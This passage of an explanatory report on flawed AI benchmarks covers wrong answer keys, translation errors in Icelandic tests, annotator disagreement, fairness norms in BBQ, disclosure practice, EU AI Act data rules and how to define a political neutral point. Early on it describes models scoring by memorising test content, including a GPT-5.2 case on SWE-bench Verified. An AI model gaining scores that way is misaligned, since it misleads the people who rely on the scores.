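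Makers who want an error rate should therefore also check a random sample. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, the best method needed a median of 1,394 checks to estimate ImageNet's error rate to within two percentage points. The 200 tasks from BIRD give a margin of about six points, which is narrow enough to show that the test has a serious problem.

### What wrong keys do to scores

If 5% of the keys are wrong, a faultless model scores 95%, because it gives the right answer to every question and loses the mark on those 5%. More generally, let e be the share of wrong keys, a the model's accuracy on the sound questions, and m the share of wrong keys that its answers match. Then

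score = a(1 − e) + me

With e = 0.05, even a model that answers every sound question correctly needs an m of at least 0.4 to score 97%. On a test of 1,000 questions, it would have to give at least 20 wrong answers that match the key's mistakes. Such a score suggests that the model has learned the errors, most likely from a copy of the test in its training data.

A model may also match a faulty key because it shares a common misconception with the question writer. And if a faulty question has two defensible answers, a faultless model will match the key about half the time by luck. If all of the 5% were like this, it would score about 97.5%. The inference is strongest when the key is plainly wrong and the matching answer is unusual.

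OpenAI found a case of this kind in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the instructions did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included details from the software's release notes about when the parameter was introduced. The model passed because it had memorized parts of the project's history, and a better programmer without that information could not have passed.

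A model that has learned the answer key's errors can also outrank a more accurate one. Suppose Model A answers 98% of the sound questions correctly and matches none of the wrong keys, while Model B answers 95% correctly and matches 80% of the wrong keys. If 5% of the keys are wrong, A scores 93.1% and B scores 94.25%. Fixing the keys would reverse their order. This unfairness to A's developer is avoidable because correcting the keys requires only evidence that reviewers agree on.

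Wrong keys matter less for rankings when they lower every score by a similar amount. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that after the FrontierMath corrections, scores rose across the board but rankings stayed similar. On PHYBench, one of the six physics tests, the effect was much less even:

| Model | Before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 89.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 39.5% | 87.6% |
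| GPT-5.6-Sol | 26.5% | 90.2% |

After auditors removed faulty questions, the gap between the first and last models shrank from 20 points to less than three. Most of the faults came from a scoring program that compared the form of expressions and so marked equivalent answers wrong, such as P/(3√6) where the key had √6P/18. The final ranking means little, partly because the gaps are so small and partly because the auditors removed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, which may have helped it more than the other models.

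Errors can also fall mostly on one group of people. Legast and colleagues lowered the marks of one sex in an experiment and showed how badly such errors can distort comparisons of fairness.

### The Icelandic audit

Tests in small languages are at particular risk of errors, because developers often make up for a lack of material with machine translation or questions written by a model. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) examined how this affects tests in Icelandic. They randomly sampled a tenth of each of 12 test sets, up to 250 items per set, for a total of 1,736 items. Three members of the team, all trained in Icelandic linguistics, labelled every sampled item as valid, flawed, or so wrong or badly written that it could affect the results.

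None of the three reviewers considered any sampled item in the machine-translated Icelandic HellaSwag valid. Fewer than 10% of the sampled items in machine-translated MMLU were valid, though the sample had only 28 items. The human-translated WinoGrande had no severely flawed items.

Some of the errors are easy to recognize without knowing Icelandic. A translation system replaced foreign surnames with Icelandic ones, turning Louis Pasteur into "Louis Guðmundsson" in a question about his work on milk. One item consisted of the word for "gases" repeated 399 times. In Belebele, a reading test, an answer that should have named the country Turkey used the word for the bird instead. Belebele's makers say that they used only human translators, but Ingimundarson and colleagues suspect that the translators used machine translation.

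Human checking seems to matter more than who or what wrote the first draft. Models wrote the questions for both IcelandicQA and MultiWikiQA from Wikipedia articles. People checked and corrected the IcelandicQA questions, and that dataset was much better, while less than half of the MultiWikiQA sample was valid. Likewise, two organizations used the same model to translate ARC, a set of American school science questions, but only 20% of the items in one version were valid, compared with 55% in the other. Material by native speakers also had faults, such as a question about when people in Iceland first boiled tap water, for which the answer key gave "at 100°C".

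The labels behind these percentages combine factual errors with bad grammar and clumsy wording, so the percentages are not rates of wrong keys. A model may well understand a clumsy sentence and answer correctly. The three reviewers often knew which tests were machine-translated, which could have made them stricter, and they agreed poorly on some sets, including HellaSwag and MMLU. They also did not measure any effect on rankings. Thellmann and colleagues found that, in several nearby languages, machine-translated MMLU ranked models much as local exams did. Rankings may therefore change little despite a good deal of bad translation, but it is harder to defend a claim that the scores measure ability in Icelandic.

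### When informed people still disagree

Suppose 100 people read a comment, and 60 call it offensive while 40 don't. They have all understood it, and discussion doesn't change their minds. If the dataset's makers use a majority vote, the correct answer in the key will be "offensive", as it would if the vote had been 99 to 1. The 40 people who disagreed would each be marked wrong on this question if they took the test.

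Most makers ask far fewer than 100 people, which adds an element of chance. If three annotators come at random from a population that is split 60/40, the majority will say "offensive" with probability

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

If 60% of potential annotators would choose one label and 40% the other, a majority vote among three randomly chosen annotators will put the minority's label in the answer key about 35% of the time. With five annotators, this still happens about 32% of the time. Adding more annotators would reduce this random error but would not remove the underlying disagreement.

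The result also depends on who the annotators are. Suppose 80% of one group and 40% of another find the comment offensive. In a panel drawn equally from both, 60% say "offensive", so that becomes the answer in the key. If four-fifths of the panel come from the second group, only 48% say so, and the answer changes to "not offensive". *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) warns that annotators' demographics may influence crowdsourced data in this way. As with the mix of topics, the makers have to choose some mix of people, and they can't work out from the votes which mix to choose.

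Makers could drop the disputed questions. *UrduMMLU* (2026) started with 17,565 exam questions that had no answer key. It removed those that an annotator had flagged or was unsure about, then discarded the 1,611 of the remaining 16,070 (10%) on which two annotators disagreed. This is reasonable for exam questions, where disagreement usually means that someone is mistaken or the question is unclear. But a test of offensive language built this way would contain only the easy cases, so its scores would not measure performance on the comments that moderators argue over.

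Another option is to score models against the whole distribution of judgements. Let p_i be the share of annotators who chose answer i, and q_i the share of the model's answers, over many attempts, that were i. One simple score is

1 − ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|

It equals 1 when the two distributions match and 0 when they have nothing in common. For the 60/40 comment:

| How often the model says "offensive" | Score with the majority key | Score with the distribution |
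|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 60% |
| 60% of the time | 60% | 100% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 90% |

The two methods rank the models differently because they measure different things. Scoring against the distribution suits a claim about how well a model reflects the range of people's judgements. A moderation tool has to keep or remove each comment, so its buyers may prefer a test with one answer per comment, as long as they can see how close the vote was. Someone who thinks moral questions have correct answers may reject both methods, since 60 people out of 100 can be wrong.

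Scoring against a distribution also has drawbacks. It needs more annotators, because a share estimated from ten people has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. It doesn't settle whose judgements to include. It is also the wrong way to handle mistakes. If 40% of annotators think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model shouldn't have to say so 40% of the time to get full marks.

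### BBQ, a mixed case

The answer key of BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, contains both kinds of judgement. Parrish and colleagues published the benchmark in 2022 to test whether language models rely on stereotypes. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two people come into a lawyer's office, one with a new briefcase and the other manoeuvring his wheelchair through the door. The question is who was unable to understand the discussion, and the correct answer is "Not enough info".

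Declining to answer is logically sound here because the text doesn't mention anyone's understanding, and informed readers would agree on that. BBQ also has versions with enough information to answer, so a model can't do well by always declining.

BBQ's answer key also reflects a norm, because it gives no credit for guesses based on what is known about groups. People often make such guesses when they lack information, and one answer can be more likely even when none is certain. The norm is easy to accept in the lawyer's office example, since using a wheelchair has nothing to do with understanding a discussion. It is more debatable when groups really do differ and someone wants a best guess. People who agree about what the text says can disagree about whether a model should ever use group membership to answer a question the text leaves open.

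Wang and colleagues object to a wider habit of treating fairness as the absence of any difference between groups. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded treating groups alike. But some differences are real or legally relevant, such as the US compulsory draft applying to men but not women. A model that ignores such differences can give wrong answers and still score well on fairness.

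One study tested whether models distinguish between groups only when they should. It used eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each, with half the questions in each calling for distinguishing between groups and half for treating them alike. One measure is the share of the first half that a model answers correctly. The other is A/(A + F), where A is the number of those correct answers and F is the number of times the model wrongly distinguishes between groups in the second half. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on BBQ and another existing fairness test, but rarely above 0.75 on either new measure. Prompts that told models to be unbiased usually made them worse at recognizing differences. For example, a model that had correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation might then say that neither sex was.

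A defender of BBQ can reply that none of this makes "Not enough info" the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues themselves class BBQ as a test of facts, because the context supports its answers, and they accept that treating groups differently in the wrong situation is unfair discrimination. This reply works if BBQ's makers claim only to measure whether a model goes beyond the text in ways that fit a stereotype, but it doesn't show that a high-scoring model is fair in general.

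The alternative also depends on norms. For one of their eight benchmarks, Wang and colleagues rewrote the BBQ questions to ask which assumption would be more harmful. For the lawyer's office question, their key marks it as more harmful to assume that the man in the wheelchair didn't understand, because they hold that assumptions do more harm when they match a stereotype. They state this principle and acknowledge that some users will reject it. Those users would need a different key, and more facts about the two men would not settle which key is right.

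## Deciding what to correct, what to disclose and what to stop claiming

Checking a test's questions and answer key produces a list of findings, such as too few questions about a region or a wrong answer in the key. The makers then have to decide what to do about each one. Four questions, in this order, settle most cases:

1. Does the finding breach the written claim? If not, the makers can leave the questions alone and describe the leaning.
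2. Can they fix it without taking a side on a contested standard? If not, they should choose a standard openly or report results under more than one.
3. Would the fix create a worse skew or an unreasonable cost elsewhere? If not, they should make it.
4. If the problem stays, would disclosure let a reader use or recompute the score differently? If so, they should publish what the reader needs. If not, they should stop making the claim.

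Without the first question, critics could object to every leaning, including those the makers intended. The question about contested standards comes before the one about how much work a correction takes because some contested changes are very easy to make, such as switching a joke's label from "offensive" to "not offensive", which takes seconds.

The answers lead to one or more of five outcomes:

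- Correct the test. The makers change the questions, key, weights or scoring to match the claim, and give the result a new version number so that nobody compares old scores with new ones by mistake.
- Narrow the claim. They change the test's name and summary to fit the questions they have.
- Publish separate scores by group, so that readers can look up the region, language or topic they care about.
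- Publish results under several standards, such as a majority key and the full distribution of votes.
- Withdraw the test, meaning that they stop offering its scores as evidence for anything.

DROP, a reading test whose questions often require counting or arithmetic, is one example. In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) took answers that DROP's official scorer accepted and changed only their spelling, date format or time format, such as "7 pm" to "19:00". The share that exactly matched the answer key fell from 100% to 33.3%, with a confidence interval of 36 to 92 points for the decrease. The experiment covered only answers that have such variants, so it doesn't show how far off DROP's overall scores are.

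If DROP is supposed to measure reading, it should not mark "19:00" wrong for its format, and accepting both forms takes no side in any dispute. Its makers should correct the scoring rule, but accept only unambiguous forms. "03/04" means 4 March to an American and 3 April to a Briton, so a scorer that allowed either reading would reward some wrong answers. In TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, rewording of this kind made answers less similar to the reference texts but had little or no effect on whether they were scored as correct. Little needs correcting there unless someone reports the similarity figures as a measure of truthfulness.

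### Six cases

| Finding | Breaches the claim? | Uncontested fix? | Worse skew or cost? | Would disclosure help? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A test for "all 24 official EU languages" has no Maltese | Yes | Yes, add Maltese questions | Only if unchecked machine translation adds errors | Yes | Correct; claim 23 languages until then |
| 3% of the keys are plainly wrong | Yes | Yes | No | Only as a stopgap | Correct and rescore every model |
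| A "general knowledge" set is 75% Western | Yes | Partly: adding questions is uncontested, but the exact mix isn't | Reweighting alone makes scores less certain | Yes, with scores by region | Add questions, state the mix and publish scores by region; or rename the test |
| Writing questions favour one group in an exam that is meant to include writing | No | None needed | Deleting them would breach the claim | Yes | Keep them and publish a separate writing score |
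| Annotators split 60/40 on whether a comment is offensive | Yes, if the makers present the majority's view as fact | No | Not applicable | Yes, with the vote shares | Publish results under several standards |
| A small team tests medical advice "for patients everywhere" in English only, for lack of money | Yes | Yes, add languages | Yes, a cost the team can't meet | Yes | Narrow the claim to English |

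Like World Facts, the Western-heavy set contains both avoidable unfairness and unavoidable bias. The makers should add questions about other places. Readers who have scores by region can then weight the regions differently if they disagree with the makers' mix.

Withdrawal suits tests that would have too little left after repairs, though none of the six cases ends that way. In the machine-translated Icelandic version of HellaSwag, for example, reviewers found no valid item in their sample. A list of the faults would not let readers recompute a meaningful score.

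Disclosure can help even when nobody can recompute the score. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) object in *Benchmarking is Broken* that the organizers of Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that five chosen models all failed, which penalizes those five compared with any later model. In an extreme case, two models each solve half of all possible questions, but the makers keep only those that the first solves and the second fails. The first then scores 100% and the second 0%. No reweighting can undo this, because the questions that the second model could solve are gone. But if the makers name the models they used for selection, readers can leave those models out of the comparison.

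A claim can also become outdated even if the questions stay the same. *EvalSafetyGap* cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which had high or very high saturation, meaning they barely separate the best models. Their makers should stop claiming that these benchmarks rank the leading models, but can still claim that they show whether a model has reached a certain level.

### Cost depends on who pays

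The missing Maltese questions and the English-only medical test are the same kind of flaw and differ only in how much they cost to fix. If a question costs $20 to write and check, adding 500 questions in each of 30 more languages would cost $300,000, which three university researchers probably can't pay. A large company could, and Wohnig and colleagues mention reports that companies spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get top scores on tests such as ARC-AGI.

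If more money would close a gap in a dataset, the gap is avoidable. With a larger budget, the three researchers behind World Facts could add questions in Khmer, but they would still have to choose whether to weight regions equally or by population. They should therefore write "we could not afford languages other than English" instead of "some language bias is unavoidable", so that funders know what to pay for.

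It also matters who makes the claim. If the researchers label their test as English-only and a large company then cites it to show that its model gives good medical advice worldwide, the company has made a new claim. It should pay for the evidence or drop the claim. *The Benchmark Trap* describes a similar point about injustice in general by the political theorist Maeve McKeown, who calls homelessness avoidable because rich states are able to end it.

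Small teams can also share the work. Wohnig and colleagues propose PeerBench, in which a community writes and reviews questions and replaces some every round. They have built a prototype but accept that writing secret questions and supervising the tests takes more effort at the start.

What is practical to check and fix also changes over time. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AI auditor that checks public benchmarks for unclear instructions, fragile test environments and unreliable graders. A team that lacked the resources to check every task two years ago may be able to do so now. It would still need people to confirm the findings and repair the tasks, since automatic checks can miss most errors, as they did with RVL-CDIP's labels.

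Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) estimate in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* that running a large test of AI agents, such as the 2,294 programming tasks of SWE-bench, costs thousands of dollars per model. They think it is rational to use only part of such a test, and object only when researchers hide that they did so, which they call "silent subsetting". If researchers disclose that a score comes from 300 tasks drawn at random, readers can allow for a wider margin of error instead of comparing it with scores on the full set as if both were equally certain.

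### What useful disclosure contains

Compare two caveats that the makers of a 1,000-question test might publish:

- "Our questions may reflect cultural biases."
- "Of our questions, 640 concern Europe and North America, 210 Asia, 90 Africa and 60 Latin America. We publish every model's accuracy on each region."

Suppose a model scores 90%, 70%, 60% and 65% on the four regions, or 81.6% overall. Librarians in Lagos expect 70% of their users' questions to be about Africa and 10% to be about each of the other regions. With the second caveat, they can work out that the model would score about 64.5% for them, with a standard error of about 3.7 points because 90 questions now carry 70% of the weight. They can't calculate anything from the first caveat, which would be true of almost any test.

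A useful disclosure therefore includes:

- where the questions came from and who wrote them
- which people and uses the scores are meant to inform
- the target mix, and the actual number of questions in each group
- who the annotators were, what they knew about the subject and how often they agreed
- how the scoring program treats valid alternative answers
- every model's score on each group, and on each question if possible
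- known gaps, such as groups with no questions and keys that reviewers dispute
- the exact version of the questions and the scoring program

Nayeem and Rafiei's six-field checklist covers much of this, but not the target mix or the scores by group. They distinguish "source users", who supply a test's content and judgements, from "target users", whose needs the scores are meant to inform. Even if the source users of a medical test built from professional exams are well documented, that doesn't establish what its scores mean for clinicians in other healthcare settings.

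Moghadasi and Ghaderi likewise separate general remarks from usable information. In their scoring, a breakdown of failures has to name the types of failure, count each one and link it to particular tasks, so a sentence such as "the model often misinterpreted the screenshot" does not qualify. They also ask for the exact contents of the software environment, because its maintainers can change what a name such as "latest" refers to.

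Makers have plenty of documentation templates to choose from. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) offers a questionnaire for evaluation methods, with worked examples for ImageNet and two tests of language models. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting framework based on 52 papers and refined through interviews with 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists. The bigger obstacle may be that documentation brings little reward. Wohnig and colleagues point out that machine learning researchers treat it as lower-status work than building models.

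### How far current tests comply

Nayeem and Rafiei examined the public documentation of 16 resources, including MMLU, GSM8K, BoolQ and eight other text benchmarks. Two people scored each resource on whether its documentation mentions an item and whether it provides something a reader can inspect, such as a data field or a scoring rule.

| Item | Mentioned | Open to inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content came from | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
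| Intended users or setting | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| How scoring treats valid alternatives | 12 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| Annotators | 9 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Web or geographic data about sources | 6 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Conventions for spelling, dates and units | 4 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The zero for intended users overstates the problem, because even a clear paragraph about them would count only as a mention. Five of the resources are also large collections of images and captions, so the shares might differ for tests alone. The result for annotators is harder to excuse, because seven of the 16 resources give no information about them and readers can't tell whose judgements they are relying on. Good documentation doesn't fix a flawed test. DROP's scoring rule is published, but it still rejected most of the reworded answers.

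Papers on AI agent benchmarks seem to disclose less than those on older, simpler tests. Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored 12 well-known benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how well they reported five things, including the software around the model, its settings and the cost of running it. The eight agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 and the four older tests 0.66. None of the eight reported what it cost to run the models. These figures are rough, since one person scored everything in a single pass and some scores were judgement calls. The audit was prompted by two reports that gave results about ten points apart for nominally the same model on SWE-bench Verified. The reports had used different software to run the model, and after an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still couldn't tell which figure to cite.

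### The objection that caveats get lost

Jason Branford and Angelie Kraft argue in *The Benchmark Trap* that repairing and documenting single datasets isn't enough, because scores circulate far beyond the conditions that produced them. One example is RealToxicityPrompts, which uses an automatic service, Perspective API, to decide whether text is toxic. Critics have described the service's biases in detail, yet the benchmark is still part of larger test suites that developers use to assess whether their models are responsible. Popular tests also give developers little reason to pay for data about Eastern or Southern regions, because such data wouldn't raise scores on mostly Western questions.

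Test makers can contribute to these harms even when they are careful and honest. Branford and Kraft draw on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who used the term "structural injustice" for harms that arise when many people follow ordinary, accepted practices. McKeown calls such injustices pure if they come only from well-meant behaviour, avoidable if powerful agents could change the situation but fail to, and deliberate if those agents keep it going for their own gain. Branford and Kraft call the injustices of benchmarking avoidable, because the harms are now foreseeable and the large labs have the power to reduce them. They reject the defence that some research is simply expensive, which they see as a self-fulfilling prophecy because current benchmarks define progress so narrowly.

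The four-question procedure can miss this kind of harm. Suppose 20 teams each publish a careful, well-documented test in English and label it as English. Every test matches its claim, but a buyer in Cambodia who needs a model for Khmer still has no evidence for choosing one, and developers have no Khmer score to improve.

The best reply is to apply the procedure to collections of tests as well. A company that cites those 20 results to call its model "the most capable in the world" is making a claim about the whole collection. Without a Khmer test, the collection doesn't support that claim, and the company can either afford to fund one or claim less. Test makers can also make a caveat harder to omit by including it in the score's label. If they publish "English medical questions: 84%" and no overall total, a journalist who copies the figure will probably copy its limits too.

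Branford and Kraft could accept much of this. They welcome more valid and transparent benchmarks, and they want researchers to treat every evaluation as limited in scope and state its purpose explicitly. But they also want the people affected to help set the standards, and regulators to support repeated local evaluations for specific uses. Test makers can't achieve that by documenting their own datasets.

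*The Benchmark Trap* argues from theory and examples that caveats get lost, but it doesn't measure how often. The examples are real, and Microsoft's claim about SuperGLUE and general AI is another. Nobody seems to have tested whether separate scores would keep caveats from getting lost.

### What EU law requires of testing data

In the European Union, some of these decisions will become legal duties for companies that sell "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The current text of the AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires training, validation and testing datasets to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, and complete and error-free "to the best extent possible". The datasets must also have appropriate statistical properties for the people on whom the company intends to use the system, and take account of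 the place and setting where it will be used. Several datasets can meet these standards jointly, so a company could make up for a test with no rural patients by adding a second test that includes them.

Companies must also address their assumptions about what the data measure, and look for biases that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. They must take appropriate measures against these biases and identify any gaps in the data that prevent compliance. If a system doesn't involve training a model, the rules apply only to its testing data.

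The intended purpose has much the same role here as the written claim in the procedure, and "to the best extent possible" leaves some room to consider cost. An introductory passage of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes labels among the data that should be free of errors, which would cover wrong answer keys. Article 10 doesn't define "sufficiently" representative or specify whose judgement decides a contested label. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) complain that recent regulation leaves the practical side of detecting and reducing bias "completely undefined".

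Their experiments also suggest that training and test data should meet different requirements, although Article 10 uses the same words for both. They removed some or all of a disadvantaged group's records from the training data of small models, and this caused less discrimination than researchers usually assume. Biased labels could do more damage, especially when other features revealed who belonged to the group. But they kept the group in the test data throughout, because they could not have measured the effect reliably without it.

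Checking results by group may require sensitive information, such as ethnicity or health. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, lets companies use such information to find and correct bias under strict conditions. For example, they must show that anonymous or synthetic data would not be enough, and delete the information once they have corrected the bias. To reduce costs, smaller companies may use a simplified form for their technical documentation and scale their quality-management procedures to their size, but they must provide the same level of protection. A company that can't afford adequate testing data would therefore probably have to narrow the system's intended purpose or not sell it.

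Article 10 doesn't regulate public benchmarks as such. Springlex's *Article 10 Data and data governance* quotes a definition of testing data as data used for an independent evaluation of a system before it goes on the market. Publishing MMLU doesn't by itself give its makers duties under Article 10. But a company that relied on MMLU as testing data for a high-risk medical system would have to make sure the questions suit that purpose.

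According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, these rules will take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. Lawmakers postponed the dates partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

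## Choosing a neutral point when the model's own views are measured

The test sets discussed so far have an answer key, even where people dispute part of it. An outlook test, which measures a model's own political or moral views, has none, because questions like "Should the rich pay higher taxes?" have no factually correct answer. Its makers instead need a neutral point, the response or score they treat as showing no lean.

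Measuring a model's political views makes sense even if the model doesn't believe anything. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, use "ideology" as shorthand for the positions a model expresses fairly stably when researchers ask it political questions. Political scientists similarly infer a legislator's ideology from votes.

### Two leans in one reading

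Suppose a test reports political lean on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Each reading combines the model's lean with the test's own slant:

reading = model's lean + test's slant

| | Reading | Lean if the slant is 0 | Lean if the slant is −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Model B | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Gap | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The gap between the models is the same in both cases, but "both models lean left" is true only if the test has no slant. Two readings aren't enough to determine which case is right, because there are three unknowns: each model's leaning and the test's slant. Testing more models doesn't help, since each one adds another unknown along with its reading. The makers of World Facts could calculate their test's bias because they had specified the value that the score should estimate. Here nobody can calculate the slant without first deciding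 what counts as zero.

Even the gap between the models' scores is unreliable if the slant affects the models unequally. If the slant moves Model A's score by −0.3 and doesn't move Model B's, A's actual lean is 0 and B's is −0.1, so B is further left even though A's score is further left.

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) had leading models vote on 48 Swiss referenda, using the official booklets that voters receive. Grok 4.20 voted No on 45 of them and Mistral Large on 40, whether the proposal was progressive or conservative. Yes was the progressive vote in 23 of the referenda and the conservative vote in 17. A model that always voted No would therefore take the conservative side 23 times and the progressive side 17 times, for a reading of (23 − 17)/40, or +0.15. If those two counts were swapped, its reading would be −0.15, so the reading depends on the mix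 of proposals. A model that always took the progressive side would have a reading of −1 with either mix.

Barmettler also gave 66 models Smartvote, a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to find candidates who share their views. All of them scored left of the centre of the Swiss parliament. On the referenda, the eight models with enough usable answers tended to agree most with centrist and centre-right parties. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict its direction on the referenda (the rank correlation was −0.25). Eight models are too few to show that the two are unrelated, but the result does not support the idea that a test's slant is constant and therefore cancels out.

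### Why deleting divisive questions doesn't help

Checking an outlook test for differential item functioning (DIF) would require matching models on overall lean instead of ability, which would make real differences of opinion look like faults in the questions. Suppose Model C scores −0.6 on abortion and +0.6 on policing, while Model D scores the reverse. Both average 0, so the check would match them and flag every question on both topics. Deleting those questions would leave only the ones on which C and D agree, and the test would then show the two models as having the same views.

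Aldahoul and colleagues found that models with moderate averages often give strongly partisan answers that offset each other. Mistral Large, for example, gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion but a strongly conservative one on policing. DIF can still help test makers find a question that one family of models misreads, perhaps because of a bad translation. But they need evidence of the misreading before they delete the question, because the test is supposed to detect differences in answers.

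### Five candidates for the neutral point

| Neutral point | What counts as no lean | Case for | Case against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of a questionnaire | A score of zero | Cheap and repeatable | The zero depends on which questions the authors wrote |
| A population's average opinion | Answers that match a named public | Surveys can measure it | It differs by country, year and group |
| Expert consensus | Views get the weight that specialists give them | Keeps out baseless claims of fact | Specialists have no special authority over values |
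| Equal treatment of opposing requests | Both sides get the same help | Needs no midpoint | Someone must decide which requests are equivalent |
| Equal approval from opposing groups | Both sides approve equally, and as much as possible | Lets people who disagree judge the answers | Someone must choose the issues and the sides |

### The centre of a questionnaire

Many early studies used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire from 2001. It has 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned", each with four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The answers produce an economic score (left to right) and a social score (libertarian to authoritarian), each from −10 to +10. No proposition has a neutral answer, so a respondent can reach the centre only if their answers cancel out.

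*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 12 studies that had given language models the Political Compass Test. Ten of them used prompts that forced the model to pick an answer. When Röttger and colleagues removed that instruction, all ten models they tested often declined to choose, and three of the four GPT models never chose. In a sample of these non-answers, 63% gave arguments for both sides. Forcing an answer therefore excludes the response that many people would call neutral.

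The wording of the prompt also mattered. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, instead of asking how it "perceives" a proposition, moved its score from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4). That shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's website in 2020. When the models wrote free text instead of picking an option, GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 propositions, and a Mistral model did so on 23. Röttger and colleagues advise researchers to limit their claims to how a model responds in one kind of use.

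Newer models seem more consistent than these 2023 ones. Barmettler cites a 2026 study in which the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation in results and the phrasing under 2%. Aldahoul and colleagues reworded their survey prompts and found substantial agreement with the original answers (an average kappa of about 0.7). Stable answers make comparisons between models more reliable, but they don't show whether a score of zero is neutral.

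A score near zero may not show that a model has moderate views. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (September 2026), Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues gave the Political Compass test to eight Gemma and Qwen models in 14 languages, with 300 combinations of language, wording and answer format at each of three levels of numerical precision. They reconstructed the test's secret scoring formula by submitting 372 random sets of answers to its website. With the answers in their usual order, a model that always picks the first option scores 0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social one, which looks authoritarian. The researchers therefore varied the order and labels of the answers so that the scores of a model that guessed, or always picked the same position, would average out to the centre.

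The smallest model, with a billion parameters, scored near the centre. Its choices pointed in the libertarian-left direction 50% of the time on both axes, as chance would give, whereas the largest Gemma model's choices pointed left 71% of the time on the economic axis. Yet the smallest model chose a "strongly" option on 79% of the economic questions, so its answers were not moderate. Debevc and colleagues conclude that small models' near-centre scores may reflect a weak signal instead of centrism.

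A weak signal from smaller models may also explain an earlier result. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) used a German voting questionnaire and found that the bias towards left-leaning parties was strongest in larger models. If smaller models answer less consistently, their scores will be closer to zero even if size has no effect on political lean. The two studies used different questionnaires, so this explanation hasn't been confirmed for the German result.

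When Debevc and colleagues told the largest Gemma model to answer as a centrist, the share of economic questions on which it chose "strongly" options fell from 61% to 21%, but the share of its economic answers that leaned left fell only from 71% to 64%. To call this a failure to be centrist, one would have to justify treating the test's zero point as the center, and Debevc and colleagues see no reason to think that it matches average opinion in any country today.

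### Public opinion and expert judgement

An average from an opinion survey at least describes real people. Aldahoul and colleagues tested 43 models on 1,221 votes in the US Congress, 1,749 Supreme Court cases, and 46 questions from a national survey of 60,000 people. Most models looked moderate compared with the justices. Compared with members of Congress, they looked moderate on the main partisan scale but liberal on civil rights. But compared with ordinary voters, every model in the analysis was on the Democratic side, and some were further left than the average strong Democrat.

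The models answered different questions in each comparison, and in a different role ("Pretend you are a U.S. voter"), so the choice of reference group may not explain the whole change. Even a single survey has more than one possible neutral point. On a scale where the average strong Democrat is at 0 and the average strong Republican is at 1, the median voter is at about 0.30. A model at 0.40 would be right of the median voter but left of the midpoint between the two partisan averages.

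Public opinion is most defensible as the neutral point when the claim is about how well a model represents a particular public. It is less defensible as a general definition of neutrality, because an unchanged model would become biased whenever opinion moved, and majorities can be wrong. A model can also match the average answer while agreeing with nobody, as when it answers 0 and half the country answers −1 and the other half +1.

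Dataset makers could instead compare models' views with majority decisions. In Barmettler's study, GPT-5.4 voted with the Swiss majority 97.9% of the time and Grok 60.4%. The referenda took place between 2021 and 2026, so GPT-5.4's training data may have included some of the results. A model that votes with the majority is also still taking a side.

Chen and Elderson Nosti (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, compare models' predicted votes with real parliamentary votes. They then place models and parties on the scales of the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate parties' positions. These ratings can show that a model votes like a particular party, but they don't establish which position is neutral.

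Another approach gives each view its due weight. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) adapts Wikipedia's neutrality policy, under which an article should present significant views in proportion, separate fact from opinion and avoid exaggerating fringe views. The result depends on whose views are counted. If 95% of climate scientists and 60% of the public accept a claim, an article can't be proportionate to both. Scientists are the better guide to whether the climate is warming, but they have no special authority on how much today's taxpayers owe to future generations.

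### Equal treatment of opposing requests

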